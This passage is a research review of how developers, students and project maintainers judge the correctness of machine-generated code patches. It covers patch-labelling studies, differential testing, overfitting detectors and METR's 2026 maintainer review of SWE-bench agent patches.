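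### Developers who could see the reference fix

Le, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, measured agreement on whether patches are correct. They took 189 patches that eight repair tools had written for 13 Java projects. Researchers who built such tools had already labeled these patches. The study recruited 35 professional developers with an average of 3.5 years of work experience, and five of them judged each patch. They saw the patch next to the reference fix, with links to the source files and the failing tests. They answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to whether the two changes were semantically equivalent, meaning that the program would behave the same way with either.

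| Level of agreement | Incorrect | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same label | 95 | 23 | 118 (62%) |
| All gave the same label, ignoring "I don't know" | 132 | 23 | 155 (82%) |
| A majority gave the same label | 152 | 35 | 187 (99%) |

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.69, where 0 means people agree no more than by chance and 1 means they always agree. Le and colleagues note that respected datasets in other fields have similar values.

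The developers agreed less about correct patches than about incorrect ones. Of the 35 patches that a majority called correct, 12 (34%) had at least one vote for "incorrect". Of the 152 that a majority called incorrect, about 20 (13%) had at least one vote for "correct". A person can show that a patch is wrong by finding one fault, but has to rule out every possible fault to confirm that it is right.

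The developers also worked quickly. Each had agreed to spend up to an hour on about 27 patches, or little more than two minutes per patch. Le and colleagues later asked 11 people who had disagreed with a majority to look again, without telling them that they had disagreed. Five of the eight who replied switched to the majority's answer, so some of the disagreement was probably due to haste.

The developers' majority labels matched the tool researchers' labels for 166 of 187 patches (89%). The developers were stricter in 19 of the 21 mismatches. They rejected 10 (23%) of the 43 patches that the tool researchers had called correct, and they also rejected the nine that the researchers had left undecided. They accepted only 2 of the 135 patches that the researchers had called incorrect. The tool researchers may have been too generous to their own tools, although they labelled competitors' patches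 too.

One of the disputed patches is for a stopwatch class. The tool researchers called it correct, and the developers called it incorrect. If a program pauses a watch and then stops it, the watch should keep the time of the pause. The reference fix therefore records a new stop time only if `runningState == STATE_RUNNING`, while the tool's patch does so only if `stopTime == -1`. The patches are equivalent if the stop time is −1 exactly when the watch is running, and checking this requires reading every other method that changes the stop time.

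A majority of developers can be wrong too. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) describes a patch for the charting library JFreeChart that three tools had produced. One tool's authors had called the patch correct, another's had called it overfitting, and the third's had left it undecided. The developers recruited by Le and colleagues judged it incorrect, and a testing tool also flagged it. But after discussing the patch with Ye and colleagues by email, the two groups that had called it overfitting or left it undecided both concluded that it was correct.

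### Running a patch against the reference fix

Differential testing compares the two versions by running them instead of reading them. Ye and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. A test generator calls functions in the program with the reference fix, using many different inputs, and turns each result into a test. For the leap-year bug, one test might require `is_leap(2000)` to return true.
2. The researchers run the new tests three times on the same program and discard any that fail, because a result that changes from run to run is useless for judging a patch.
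3. They run the remaining tests on the program with the candidate patch. If any test fails, the two versions behave differently on that input, and the researchers label the patch overfitting. If all the tests pass, they label it correct.

The label "correct" is the less reliable of the two, because the generator may never have tried an input that reveals the error. One random year has a 1 in 400 chance of exposing the `% 100` patch, and 100 random years have a chance of 1 − (399/400)^100, or about 22%. Some generators do better by looking for inputs that run each branch of the program, which would lead them to try a year such as 2000.

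Le and colleagues tried two test generators. DiffTGen targets the code where the two versions differ, and Randoop builds random sequences of calls. Of the 152 patches that a majority of developers called incorrect, DiffTGen caught 27, Randoop caught 31, and together they caught 51 (34%). The paper's figure of "fewer than a fifth" is roughly true of each tool alone, but not of the two combined. Neither tool flagged a patch that the majority considered correct.

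Ye and colleagues tested 638 patches from 14 repair tools with about 4.5 million tests generated by Randoop and EvoSuite, which searches for inputs that reach more branches. The tests flagged 274 (72%) of the 381 patches that researchers had labeled as overfitting in published work. EvoSuite's tests flagged 248 of them and Randoop's flagged 118. The tests did worst on patches for Closure, a JavaScript compiler that needs complicated inputs, where they flagged 9 of 37.

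Wu and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies' detection rates of 34% and 72%, because the studies used different patches, labels and settings. DiffTGen, which both teams ran with similar settings, caught 18% of the wrong patches in the first study and 38% in the second, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with the choice of generator.

### Wrong patches published as correct

The other 257 patches in Ye and colleagues' collection had been published as correct. Of these, 160 were identical to the reference fix apart from formatting and comments. Sixteen of the remaining 97 failed at least one generated test. Ye and colleagues examined those 16 by hand and found that 10 were wrong, which the original authors confirmed. The 10 wrong patches came from six of the 14 tools.

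Two of the 10 patches came from the tool CapGen and were for a function that reads a text pattern. When the function meets a quotation mark, it should call `next(pos)` to move to the next character. CapGen produced three patches that add this call. One puts it inside the `if` block that checks for a quotation mark, as the developers did. The other two put it one or two lines earlier, so it runs whether or not there is a quotation mark. The researchers who built CapGen had labeled all three correct, but these two made the program run out of memory on ten of the generated inputs, a fault few people would notice by reading the code.

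The other six patches were false alarms, for several reasons:

- *Meaningless input.* A generated test set a tolerance for comparing numbers to about −1,397, although a tolerance can't be negative.
- *Different source of the same error.* Two patches raised the right error, but from a different function.
- *Rounding.* One patch returned 15.104412573075518, while the reference fix looked up a stored value of 15.104412573075516.
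- *Flaws in the reference fix.* Two patches failed because of weaknesses in the developers' own code. One raised an error for an invalid number that the reference fix silently ignored.

Ye and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 2.3% (6 of 257), but this includes 160 patches identical to the reference fix, which were very unlikely to fail. Among the correct patches that differed from the reference fix, the rate was about 7%, and 6 of the 16 warnings were false. A failed test is therefore a good reason to re-examine a patch, but someone still has to decide whether the difference matters.

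Ye and colleagues also checked the other 81 patches by hand and found two that differ from the reference fix in a case no test had tried. When an argument is missing, these patches raise a different error. It is debatable whether this makes them wrong. If it does, 12 of the 97 non-identical patches (12%) had the wrong label.

Another check gave a similar result. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches* (2019) started with 185 patches published as correct. It dropped two that an earlier study had found to be wrong and six more after a vote. Wu and colleagues report that 45 of the remaining 177 patches differed in their code from the developers' fixes. Counting the eight dropped patches, about 15% of the non-identical patches (8 of 53) were wrong. The two collections probably overlap, so the confirmation is only partly independent.

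Recoder, one of the tools in the 2024 experiment, shows that a second checker does not remove the problem. For *A Syntax-Guided Edit Decoder for Neural Program Repair* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), two authors compared every passing patch with the reference fix and counted it as correct only if both approved it. Their kappa was 0.98, almost perfect agreement, yet several of the patches they approved later turned out to be deceptive, as mentioned earlier. In a revised version of the paper, the introduction still gives 53 correctly repaired bugs in the main benchmark, while the abstract and results give 51, with no explanation of the difference or list of the patches that changed. If the lower count reflects the removal of deceptive patches, both checkers had made the same mistakes. Kappa can't detect shared mistakes because it measures only whether people agree.

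### Detectors that work without a reference fix

A bug that is still open has no reference fix to compare a patch against, so researchers have built overfitting detectors. These use the patch, the program and its tests to try to predict whether a passing patch is wrong. If the detectors worked well, they could warn a reviewer before approval.

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, tested six detectors of overfitting patches. Many earlier evaluations had combined patches from different sources, and some had added human-written fixes to get more correct examples. Williams and colleagues instead used two sets of patches, each produced under uniform conditions, to match the mix a developer would see. One set had 819 patches from ten older tools, and 16% of those patches were correct. The other had 170 patches from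 RepairLLaMA, a language model adapted for program repair, and 37% were correct.

One detector crashed on more than half of the first set, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison. The table shows results for three of the other five detectors.

| Detector | Older tools: wrong patches accepted | Older tools: correct patches accepted | RepairLLaMA: wrong patches accepted | RepairLLaMA: correct patches accepted |
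|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidator, which runs extra tests | 65% | 92% | 88% | 89% |
| A detector that scores how natural the code looks | 51% | 54% | 77% | 79% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model | 13% | 45% | 23% | 37% |

On RepairLLaMA's patches, the first two detectors accepted wrong patches almost as often as correct ones, so filtering with them would hardly change the share of wrong patches. LLM4PatchCorrect was better at rejecting wrong patches but also rejected more than half of the correct ones. About 51% of the patches it accepted were wrong, compared with 63% before filtering. A detector that gives higher scores to natural-looking code may do badly here because language models write natural-looking code even when it is wrong.

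Williams and colleagues also compared the detectors with picking patches at random. If a bug has *N* patches and *K* of them are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch by looking at *n* is:

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If two of four patches are correct, looking at two gives an 83% chance of finding a correct one, and looking at three makes it certain. The older tools had produced a correct patch for 45 bugs. On 71% to 96% of those bugs, depending on the detector, picking patches at random with a 95% chance of finding a correct one took no more inspections than using the detector.

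This comparison puts the detectors at a disadvantage in two ways. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could beat a random pick. Without those bugs, the range is 55% to 93%. The researchers also assumed that a developer using a detector would inspect every wrong patch it accepted before reaching a correct one. For Closure-62, which had 4 correct patches and 14 wrong ones, a detector that accepted all 18 would count as needing 15 inspections, while random picking from the same patches counts as needing 9. The acceptance rates in the table do not depend on this assumption, and they are still discouraging.

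Some filters help. Wu and colleagues describe an evaluation of how often the first patch listed by each of ten repair tools was correct. PRISM, a newer filter, raised the number of correct first patches from 176 to 185. The older PATCH-SIM lowered it to 127 because it discarded correct patches. PRISM's developers ran this evaluation themselves. Neither this study nor the one by Williams and colleagues tested patches from coding agents.

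### How label errors affect acceptance rates

Labels for agent patches often come from a benchmark's own tests. Wu and colleagues point out that this mislabels wrong patches that pass the tests and valid alternatives that fail them. The record of which tests passed can also be faulty. In one study they cite, fixing the software that reads the test logs changed the results for 64 patches in one version of SWE-bench and 79 in another.

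Wu and colleagues recommend keeping "uncertain" as a separate label, because a dispute over whether a patch is correct may come from a vague bug report, an invalid test input or an arbitrary choice in the reference fix. About two-thirds of the SWE-bench patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected by hand belong in this category. A study that labels every such patch correct or incorrect hides this uncertainty, and one that leaves them out measures reviewers only on the easier cases.

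Label errors can push a measured false acceptance rate up or down. Suppose a share *e* of the patches labelled wrong are in fact correct. If reviewers accept truly wrong patches at rate *w* and correct ones at rate *r*, the measured rate is:

(1 − *e*)*w* + *er*

With *w* = 0.5, *r* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, the measured rate is 54% instead of 50%, so reviewers look more careless than they are.

The opposite error, labelling wrong patches as correct, can make reviewers look more careful than they are. Suppose researchers label 10 of 100 wrong patches as correct because they are so convincing. If reviewers accept 9 of those 10 and 40 of the other 90, their true false acceptance rate is 49%. The study would report 44% (40 of 90), because it leaves out the patches that are hardest to recognise as wrong. It would also count the reviewers' 9 mistakes as good decisions.

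Recruiting more participants does not correct labeling errors. In the Amsterdam experiment, 73 students judged each of 17 wrong patches, so one incorrect label would affect 73 answers. The 2024 experiment had nine deceptive suggestions, each shown to four or five people on average. If one of them were correct and everyone who saw it had submitted it, the share of overfitting patches among people with deceptive suggestions would fall from 67.5% to about 63%, still far above the 15% for people without a suggestion. One bad label therefore could not explain the main result, but a difference of a few percentage points between two groups of reviewers would be much less reliable.

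## Beginners checking code written by a machine

Without a reference fix, a reviewer has to rely on their own ability to read code, and beginners have little of that ability. The 2014 and 2024 repair experiments found no sign that experience protects people from wrong suggestions, but most of their participants had programmed for years. Studies of real beginners mostly concern generated code in general, not patches for existing bugs, so how beginners judge patches can only be inferred from them.

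Checking code takes at least three skills, and a person can have one without the others. A reviewer of the leap-year patch has to read it well enough to see that it treats every century year as an ordinary year. They have to suspect a fault, perhaps because they half remember an exception to the rule. They also have to find an input that exposes the fault, such as the year 2000.

### Predicting what the code does

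*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well beginners read generated code. The 32 participants had taken one introductory programming course, and each worked on five short Python functions written by the language model Code Llama. For each function, students first read a description of what it should do and wrote down the result they expected for three inputs. They then read the code and wrote down what they thought it would return for the same inputs. The code was wrong in half of the 160 tasks, and the researchers reminded students that it might contain bugs.

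One function was supposed to spell each word in a list backwards and then sort the list. A faulty version did this:

```
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
words.sort()
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
```

In Python, `word[::-1]` is the word spelled backwards. For "cat" and "dog", the right answer is "god", "tac". The faulty version reverses the words again after sorting them and returns "dog", "cat".

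Students got all three answers right from the description in 95 tasks (59%), but from the code in only 52 (32.5%). Requiring three right answers is strict, and the share of individual answers they got right was higher, at about 81% from the descriptions and 45% from the code. They did significantly worse when the code was wrong. Even in the 95 tasks where they had understood the description, they predicted the code's behaviour correctly in only 40.

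Much of the trouble came from unfamiliar Python. Eighteen students came across features they did not know, such as `[::-1]`, and 13 came across library functions they did not understand. Seven had trouble with more basic ideas. One of them saw a function that called itself, thought this was a mistake, and answered that the function would always raise an error.

Sixteen students said they had noticed that some code was wrong but couldn't predict what it would return. Ten of them could say exactly where the code departed from the description.

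Zi and colleagues also suspect automation bias. At least once, 29 of the 32 students gave the same answer for the code as for the description, although the code returned something else. They seem to have reasoned about what the function was meant to do, not what it did. But only three students said they had assumed the code was right. Each student also gave 15 answers about code, so one such answer is weak evidence of a habit. A student who couldn't follow the code might also have given the intended result as a best guess. The students read no code written by people, so we can't tell whether it mattered that a machine had written it.

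The study had no comparison group of experienced programmers. The 12 students who had programmed before their course got 48% of individual answers about the code right and the other 20 got 44% right, but the difference was not significant.

Comments in the code made no clear difference to the students' success either, but they may affect what people accept. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment in which comments influenced how much generated JavaScript 173 programmers adopted, regardless of their expertise.

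### Repairing bugs that the tests have caught

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. Students described a programming task to GPT-4o mini, and the system ran the model's code against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, the system asked the same model for five broken versions and gave the student the first one that compiled and failed a test. The student could edit the code or write another prompt, but new code that passed usually came back with a new bug.

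The injected bugs were small. In a function that counted negative numbers, one bug added two for each number instead of one. In a function that looked for the last zero in an array, one bug started the search just past the end of the array, and another returned a position that was off by one.

The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one task. When a session began with an injected bug, the student's next action resolved it in 89.9% of cases, compared with 51.2% for natural bugs. The 89.9% overstates how often students found and repaired the bug, because a new prompt counted as a success if the model's next code would have passed before the system put another bug in it. A student could therefore succeed without locating the first bug.

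Students began by editing the code in 67.6% of these cases, and 92.2% of those who did so got it to pass without another prompt. They therefore fixed about 62% of the first injected bugs by hand straight away. The paper does not count bugs that students found but failed to fix.

Injected bugs were not necessarily easier than natural ones for the same student. They appeared only after the student had written a prompt good enough to produce correct code, and they left that code one small change away from working. A natural bug could come from a misunderstanding of the whole task.

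Students also had help that the reviewer of an overfitting patch lacks. The course staff warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the tests showed them a case that failed. The study therefore measured whether students could read and repair code, but not whether they would suspect a fault or find an input that exposed it. A student who can correct an off-by-one error after a failed test might still approve the `% 100` patch.

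The data provide little evidence on whether students improved with practice. Students edited first in 67.6% of their opening responses to injected bugs but, by subtraction, in only about 38% of later ones. This drop is weak evidence of growing reliance on the model, because a session reached another round only if the student wrote another prompt. Later rounds therefore came disproportionately from students who preferred prompting. In a questionnaire, many students called the exercise useful practice in debugging and understanding code, but the researchers did not test debugging skill before and after it.

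### Finding an input that exposes the fault

An earlier exercise at the same university tested this skill directly. *BugSpotter* (Pădurean, Denny and Singla, 2024) gave 741 beginners three short C functions, each with a description and a bug. For each function, students had to supply an input, the wrong result the function would produce and the right result.

One sample function calculates average rainfall, ignoring invalid readings, and should print "no rain" if there are no valid ones. The faulty version leaves out that check and divides by zero. It still gives the right average for an ordinary list, so to find the bug the student has to think of a list with no valid readings. The leap-year patch requires the same kind of thinking.

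For bugs written by language models, students succeeded 67.2%, 40.5% and 39.2% of the time on the three problems. Some of those who failed may have found a suitable input but miscalculated the faulty function's result. But all the students knew there was a bug to find, which a reviewer does not know. The study had no comparison group of experienced programmers.

People seldom try unusual inputs unless somebody asks them to. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students, nine from an introductory course and ten from an advanced one, spend an hour building a budgeting app with an AI tool. Vibe coding means describing software to a model and judging the result mainly by running it. Of the students' 1,164 interactions with the app, 1,067 tested ordinary uses. Only 26 (2.2%) tested unusual inputs such as negative numbers or empty fields,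 and no student wrote an automated test.

Nine of the ten advanced students read some of the code, compared with four of the nine beginners. The groups differed less in testing. Six advanced students and four beginners tried at least one unusual input, a difference that means little with so few people. Geng and colleagues also point out that many students never got the basic features working, so they had little reason to test rare cases.

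### Distrust without the means to check

Beginners know that generated code can be wrong. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups agreed to a similar extent that generated code may look correct while hiding deeper problems. But the only respondents who said they never checked the code before using it were non-developers, while about 45% of the professionals said they always checked. Non-developers were also the most likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code. Survey respondents may describe their habits too favourably, and people who distrust generated code in general may still not suspect a particular line.

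A reliable automatic check may make up for some of the skill beginners lack. In their small experiment with the program prover, Huang and colleagues found that programmers with less than five years of experience solved more tasks with GPT-4o mini than without it, while more experienced programmers solved somewhat fewer. Participants did not have to recognise wrong fixes unaided, because the prover checked them.

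A check that rejects bad code does not show a beginner what to do next. Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, report that 65.2% of the students who used a chatbot submitted code closely matching its output at some point, though none did so on their first attempt. Several repeatedly pasted an error message into the chatbot, tried its suggestion and got another error.

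| Study | Reading the code | Suspecting a fault | Finding an exposing input | More experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues | measured | only in students' comments | inputs supplied | none |
| Pădurean and colleagues (2024) | partly measured | students knew of the bug | measured | none |
| Pădurean and colleagues (2026) | measured through repairs | tests revealed the bug | tests supplied the input | none |
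| Geng and colleagues | recorded who read code | not measured | recorded who tried unusual inputs | advanced students |
| Fawzy and colleagues | self-reported difficulty | self-reported general distrust | not measured | professionals |
| Huang and colleagues | measured through repairs | prover revealed the bug | not needed | programmers with five or more years |

None of these studies compared how well beginners and professionals find faults that the tests missed, which is what the reviewer of an overfitting patch has to do.

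### What reaches the maintainers

If beginners can't check an agent's code, somebody else may have to. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people made with coding agents. It scored each person by dividing their total GitHub commits (recorded changes) by the age of their account, then split the group in half by score.

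The less experienced half of contributors submitted pull requests with 2.15 times as many commits and 1.47 times as many changed files as those from the more experienced half. Their pull requests also received 4.52 times as many review comments, took 5.16 times as long to merge and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. For documentation changes, projects accepted 75.4% of the less experienced group's pull requests and 93.1% of the more experienced group's.

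Asdaque and colleagues conclude that novices shift the work of checking onto reviewers. The review comments partly support this, but the waiting times do not show how long anyone spent reviewing, since a pull request that stays open for three days may have had ten minutes of attention. The researchers also read the 15 most heavily discussed feature requests from the less experienced group, and mostly describe problems with fitting the code into the project. In one case, the contributor kept committing new time limits to get the code through the project's automated checks, probably because they could not reproduce the environment where the checks run on their own computer.

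The measure of experience is also doubtful, because it would classify veterans who work mainly on private code as inexperienced and could classify newcomers who commit many small changes as experienced.

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, measured developers' experience within each project by the share of its pull requests they had written or reviewed. They counted the top fifth of developers as core and the rest as peripheral. Among 9,427 completed agent pull requests, the acceptance rate was almost the same for core developers (72.8%) and peripheral ones (72.3%). Peripheral developers are not necessarily beginners, and the researchers left out anyone who had written no pull requests before 2025, which probably removed many of the least experienced people.

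Their data also suggest another explanation for the large differences that Asdaque and colleagues found. In about 93% of the accepted pull requests, the person who gave the agent its task also merged the result. If this was also common in the collection Asdaque and colleagues studied, many of the fast merges with few comments may have had no outside reviewer. For routine maintenance changes, the more experienced half received an average of only 0.13 review comments per pull request.

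Among the pull requests that people merged themselves, peripheral developers merged 19.1% without running any automated checks, and core developers merged 11.2% that way. Less experienced contributors may therefore create extra work for reviewers in some projects and bypass review and testing in others. Neither study tested whether the merged code was correct, so the extra comments could mean that reviewers caught more faults or just had more code to discuss.

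## Project maintainers judging agent patches that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which maintainers of well-known open-source projects reviewed agents' patches for those projects. Most of the patches had passed the tests. Their task was closer to ordinary code review than most of the repair experiments, whose participants were new to the code. But the study measures how often maintainers would merge a passing patch, not how often they approve a wrong one.

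### Patches and reviewers

The researchers recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). All three are Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI, another research organisation, generated the patches in runs with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

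The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 30 of those 265, and each of the other models wrote between 51 and 63. The remaining 31 are apparently the failed patches that maintainers reviewed as a side check.

Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood before the fix. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The projects' automated checks no longer worked on such old code, so the researchers told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. The maintainers were therefore in much the same position as someone who reads the leap-year patch and knows only that its tests passed. They also had to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones.

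METR's researchers told maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. This matters because some maintainers reject code for looking machine-written. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes pull requests that maintainers closed because they opposed AI contributions in general, and others where the only stated reason was that the change looked AI-generated. METR's blinding was imperfect, since agents' code often has a recognisable style and maintainers may have remembered the human fixes their projects had merged.

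### The human baseline

Maintainers also refuse good patches, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes for the same issues, about half of the total, chosen at random. Every one passed the tests and had been good enough to merge at the time, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%. Many of the refusals seem to have been over small remaining problems, since maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

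To correct for this strictness, the researchers divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. The reported averages imply that a typical agent in the study passed the tests on about 58 of 100 tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives 34, so the gap between the automated score and the maintainers' score shrinks from 35 percentage points to 24. This corrected gap is the study's main result (24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7).

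| | Agent patches that passed the tests | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by maintainers | about 40% | 68% |
| Rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable | about 60% | about 85% |

The figures for agents in this table, which follow from the study's averages, mean that maintainers refused about 60% of the passing patches. After the correction, about 41% would not be merged, a share METR describes as roughly half.

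The study's margins of error understate the uncertainty in the corrected figure because they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Across that range, the share of unmergeable patches would rise with the baseline from about 26% to 50%.

The correction also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should have refused. Let *m* be the share of passing patches that deserve to be merged, *r* the chance that a maintainer accepts one of these, and *w* the chance that a maintainer accepts one that does not deserve it. The overall acceptance rate is then *a* = *mr* + (1 − *m*)*w*, which gives:

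*m* = (*a* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*)

With *a* = 0.40, *r* = 0.68 and *w* = 0, the share of mergeable patches is 59%, as in the study. If maintainers mistakenly accepted a fifth of the undeserving patches (*w* = 0.2), the share would be 42%. The study did not measure *w*, which here covers badly written patches as well as wrong ones.

### Why maintainers refused patches

For each refusal, the maintainer gave a main reason:

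- *Core functionality*: the patch does not resolve the issue correctly, or it has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- *Code quality*: the patch is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

A fourth category, "other", covers refusals with no documented reason.

Only the first two reasons mean that a reviewer caught a wrong patch. The `% 100` patch would probably count as a core functionality fault. A leap-year fix that was correct for every year but duplicated a calculation from elsewhere in the project would count as a code quality problem, and merging it would not produce wrong dates.

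METR charts these reasons for each model but does not state how many refusals involved each one. The researchers, quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, attribute "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. Damage to other code seems to have been a less common reason. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul notes in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that maintainers rarely gave it.

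Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Some increase was expected because they reviewed 51 of its patches, compared with 30 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches at about the same rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5's quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

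The overall refusal rate combines refusals over functional faults with refusals over style. As agents improve, a larger share of refusals may concern style, so a maintainer who refuses as many patches as before may be catching fewer bugs. No one ran the code to confirm the functional complaints. If a maintainer misread a correct patch and reported a bug in it, the study would count that as a functional fault.

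### How many wrong patches got through

The study does not give a false acceptance rate. Calculating one would require independently checking which patches were wrong, including those the maintainers accepted, and the researchers did not do this.

The acceptance figures alone tell us little about how many wrong patches the maintainers approved. When Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on other passing patches from the same benchmark, 19.78% failed. If the same share of the 265 patches in the maintainers' study were wrong, that would be about 52 patches. Maintainers accepted roughly 105 patches, so they could have accepted all 52 wrong ones or none. Their functional complaints make it unlikely that they accepted all 52, but we can't narrow the range much further. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so running those tests on the accepted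 patches could give a first estimate.

The best available clue comes from the 31 patches that failed the benchmark's tests. They covered 27 issues, and maintainers would have merged a patch for only one (3.7%). METR treats this patch as valid and the test result as mistaken, but the maintainer may have approved a wrong patch. Either way, maintainers refused nearly all the failing patches, although they could not run the tests.

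This is a good sign, but it is weak evidence about overfitting patches, which are probably harder to recognise as wrong. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample. With one case in 27, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 18%.

The benchmark's tests may also reject good patches more often than this small sample suggests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for an issue in pylint, a Python code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A working fix that gives the function another name therefore fails.

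The main results of the maintainers' study assume that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If the tests wrongly rejected many patches, the results understate the agents' performance and the 24-point gap is too wide. Correcting for the one case in 27 barely changed the results, but the audit suggests that the right correction could be larger. The finding that maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that passed does not depend on this assumption.

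### Objections to the study

The comparison favours human patches because each agent had one attempt, whereas people usually revise a pull request after review, and the human patches in the study were the versions that projects finally merged. A maintainer who requests changes is often asking for ten more minutes of work, much of which an agent could do if given the comments. METR says that its results do not show a limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

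Letting agents revise their patches after review would help less with the patches that matter most here, the wrong ones that maintainers accept on first reading. Those patches would stay as they were, because an agent can respond to a complaint about a bug only if the reviewer has noticed it.

The models are also old, dating from between mid-2024 and late 2025. The study's co-author Joel Becker, as reported by The Decoder, pointed out that even a large gap closes quickly at the current pace of progress. Maintainers' experience since then is mixed. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he recalls that the fixes used to be plainly wrong or to cover up symptoms, and says that over the past year they have become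 roughly right.

Andrew Lamb, who reviews pull requests for the query engine Apache DataFusion, is less satisfied. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that he still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" in a narrow sense but treats a symptom instead of the root cause. These are two people's impressions, and neither person compared the patches systematically.

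Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer benchmark that tries to grade solutions by maintainers' standards. More than 20 maintainers helped create its 150 tasks, and a solution passes only if it has no fault that would make a maintainer block it. The company reports that even the most capable models struggled when the benchmark came out in June 2026. Cognition sells a coding agent, and models have improved since, so this is only modest evidence that the gap has lasted.

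The setting was also artificial. The maintainers knew they were in a study and that nothing they accepted would be merged. They earned an hourly fee, plus a bonus if their peers judged their reviews to be high quality, which may have encouraged them to look for faults. Lamb's project, by comparison, had 500 open pull requests in mid-October 2026. A volunteer with a queue like that would probably read each one less closely than someone paid by the hour, and might miss more wrong patches than the study's maintainers did.

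Ritter raises a different objection in LeadDev, that good style is partly a matter of opinion. The corrected gap did vary a lot between projects, at 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether the projects have different standards or one reviewer was unusually strict. But taste can hardly explain the whole gap. Agents still did much worse than people when the researchers counted any patch at least 80% of the way to being mergeable as a success, which should exclude most complaints about finishing touches.

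Maintainers also saw several patches for the same issue in successive rounds, so they might have become stricter or more lenient as they learned what a good fix looked like. The researchers found no sign of this. The chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per round (p = 0.67), but the implied confidence interval runs from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of about 9, so a moderate effect is possible.

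### The smaller review of August 2025

Seven months earlier, METR had published a smaller review with a similar result. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two other projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs. The researchers then read one randomly chosen run for each of 15 issues. Four of these had passed the tests, but none of the four was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and most had other shortcomings, such as poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its core functionality. One function for cutting up text gave the right results but was long-winded and didn't use a helper function the project already had. The researchers estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each of the 18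 issues. The reviewers were METR's own staff, who could see the human solution and knew they were judging an agent. The review shows that a patch can be unmergeable without being wrong, but four passing patches are too few to give a useful estimate of how many passing patches are wrong.

### What familiarity with the code adds

Maintainers in the March 2026 study, without running any code, reported functional faults in patches that had passed the tests. In the 2022 and 2024 repair experiments, students accepted most of the wrong patches they saw or submitted overfitting patches of their own. Expertise could plausibly explain the difference.

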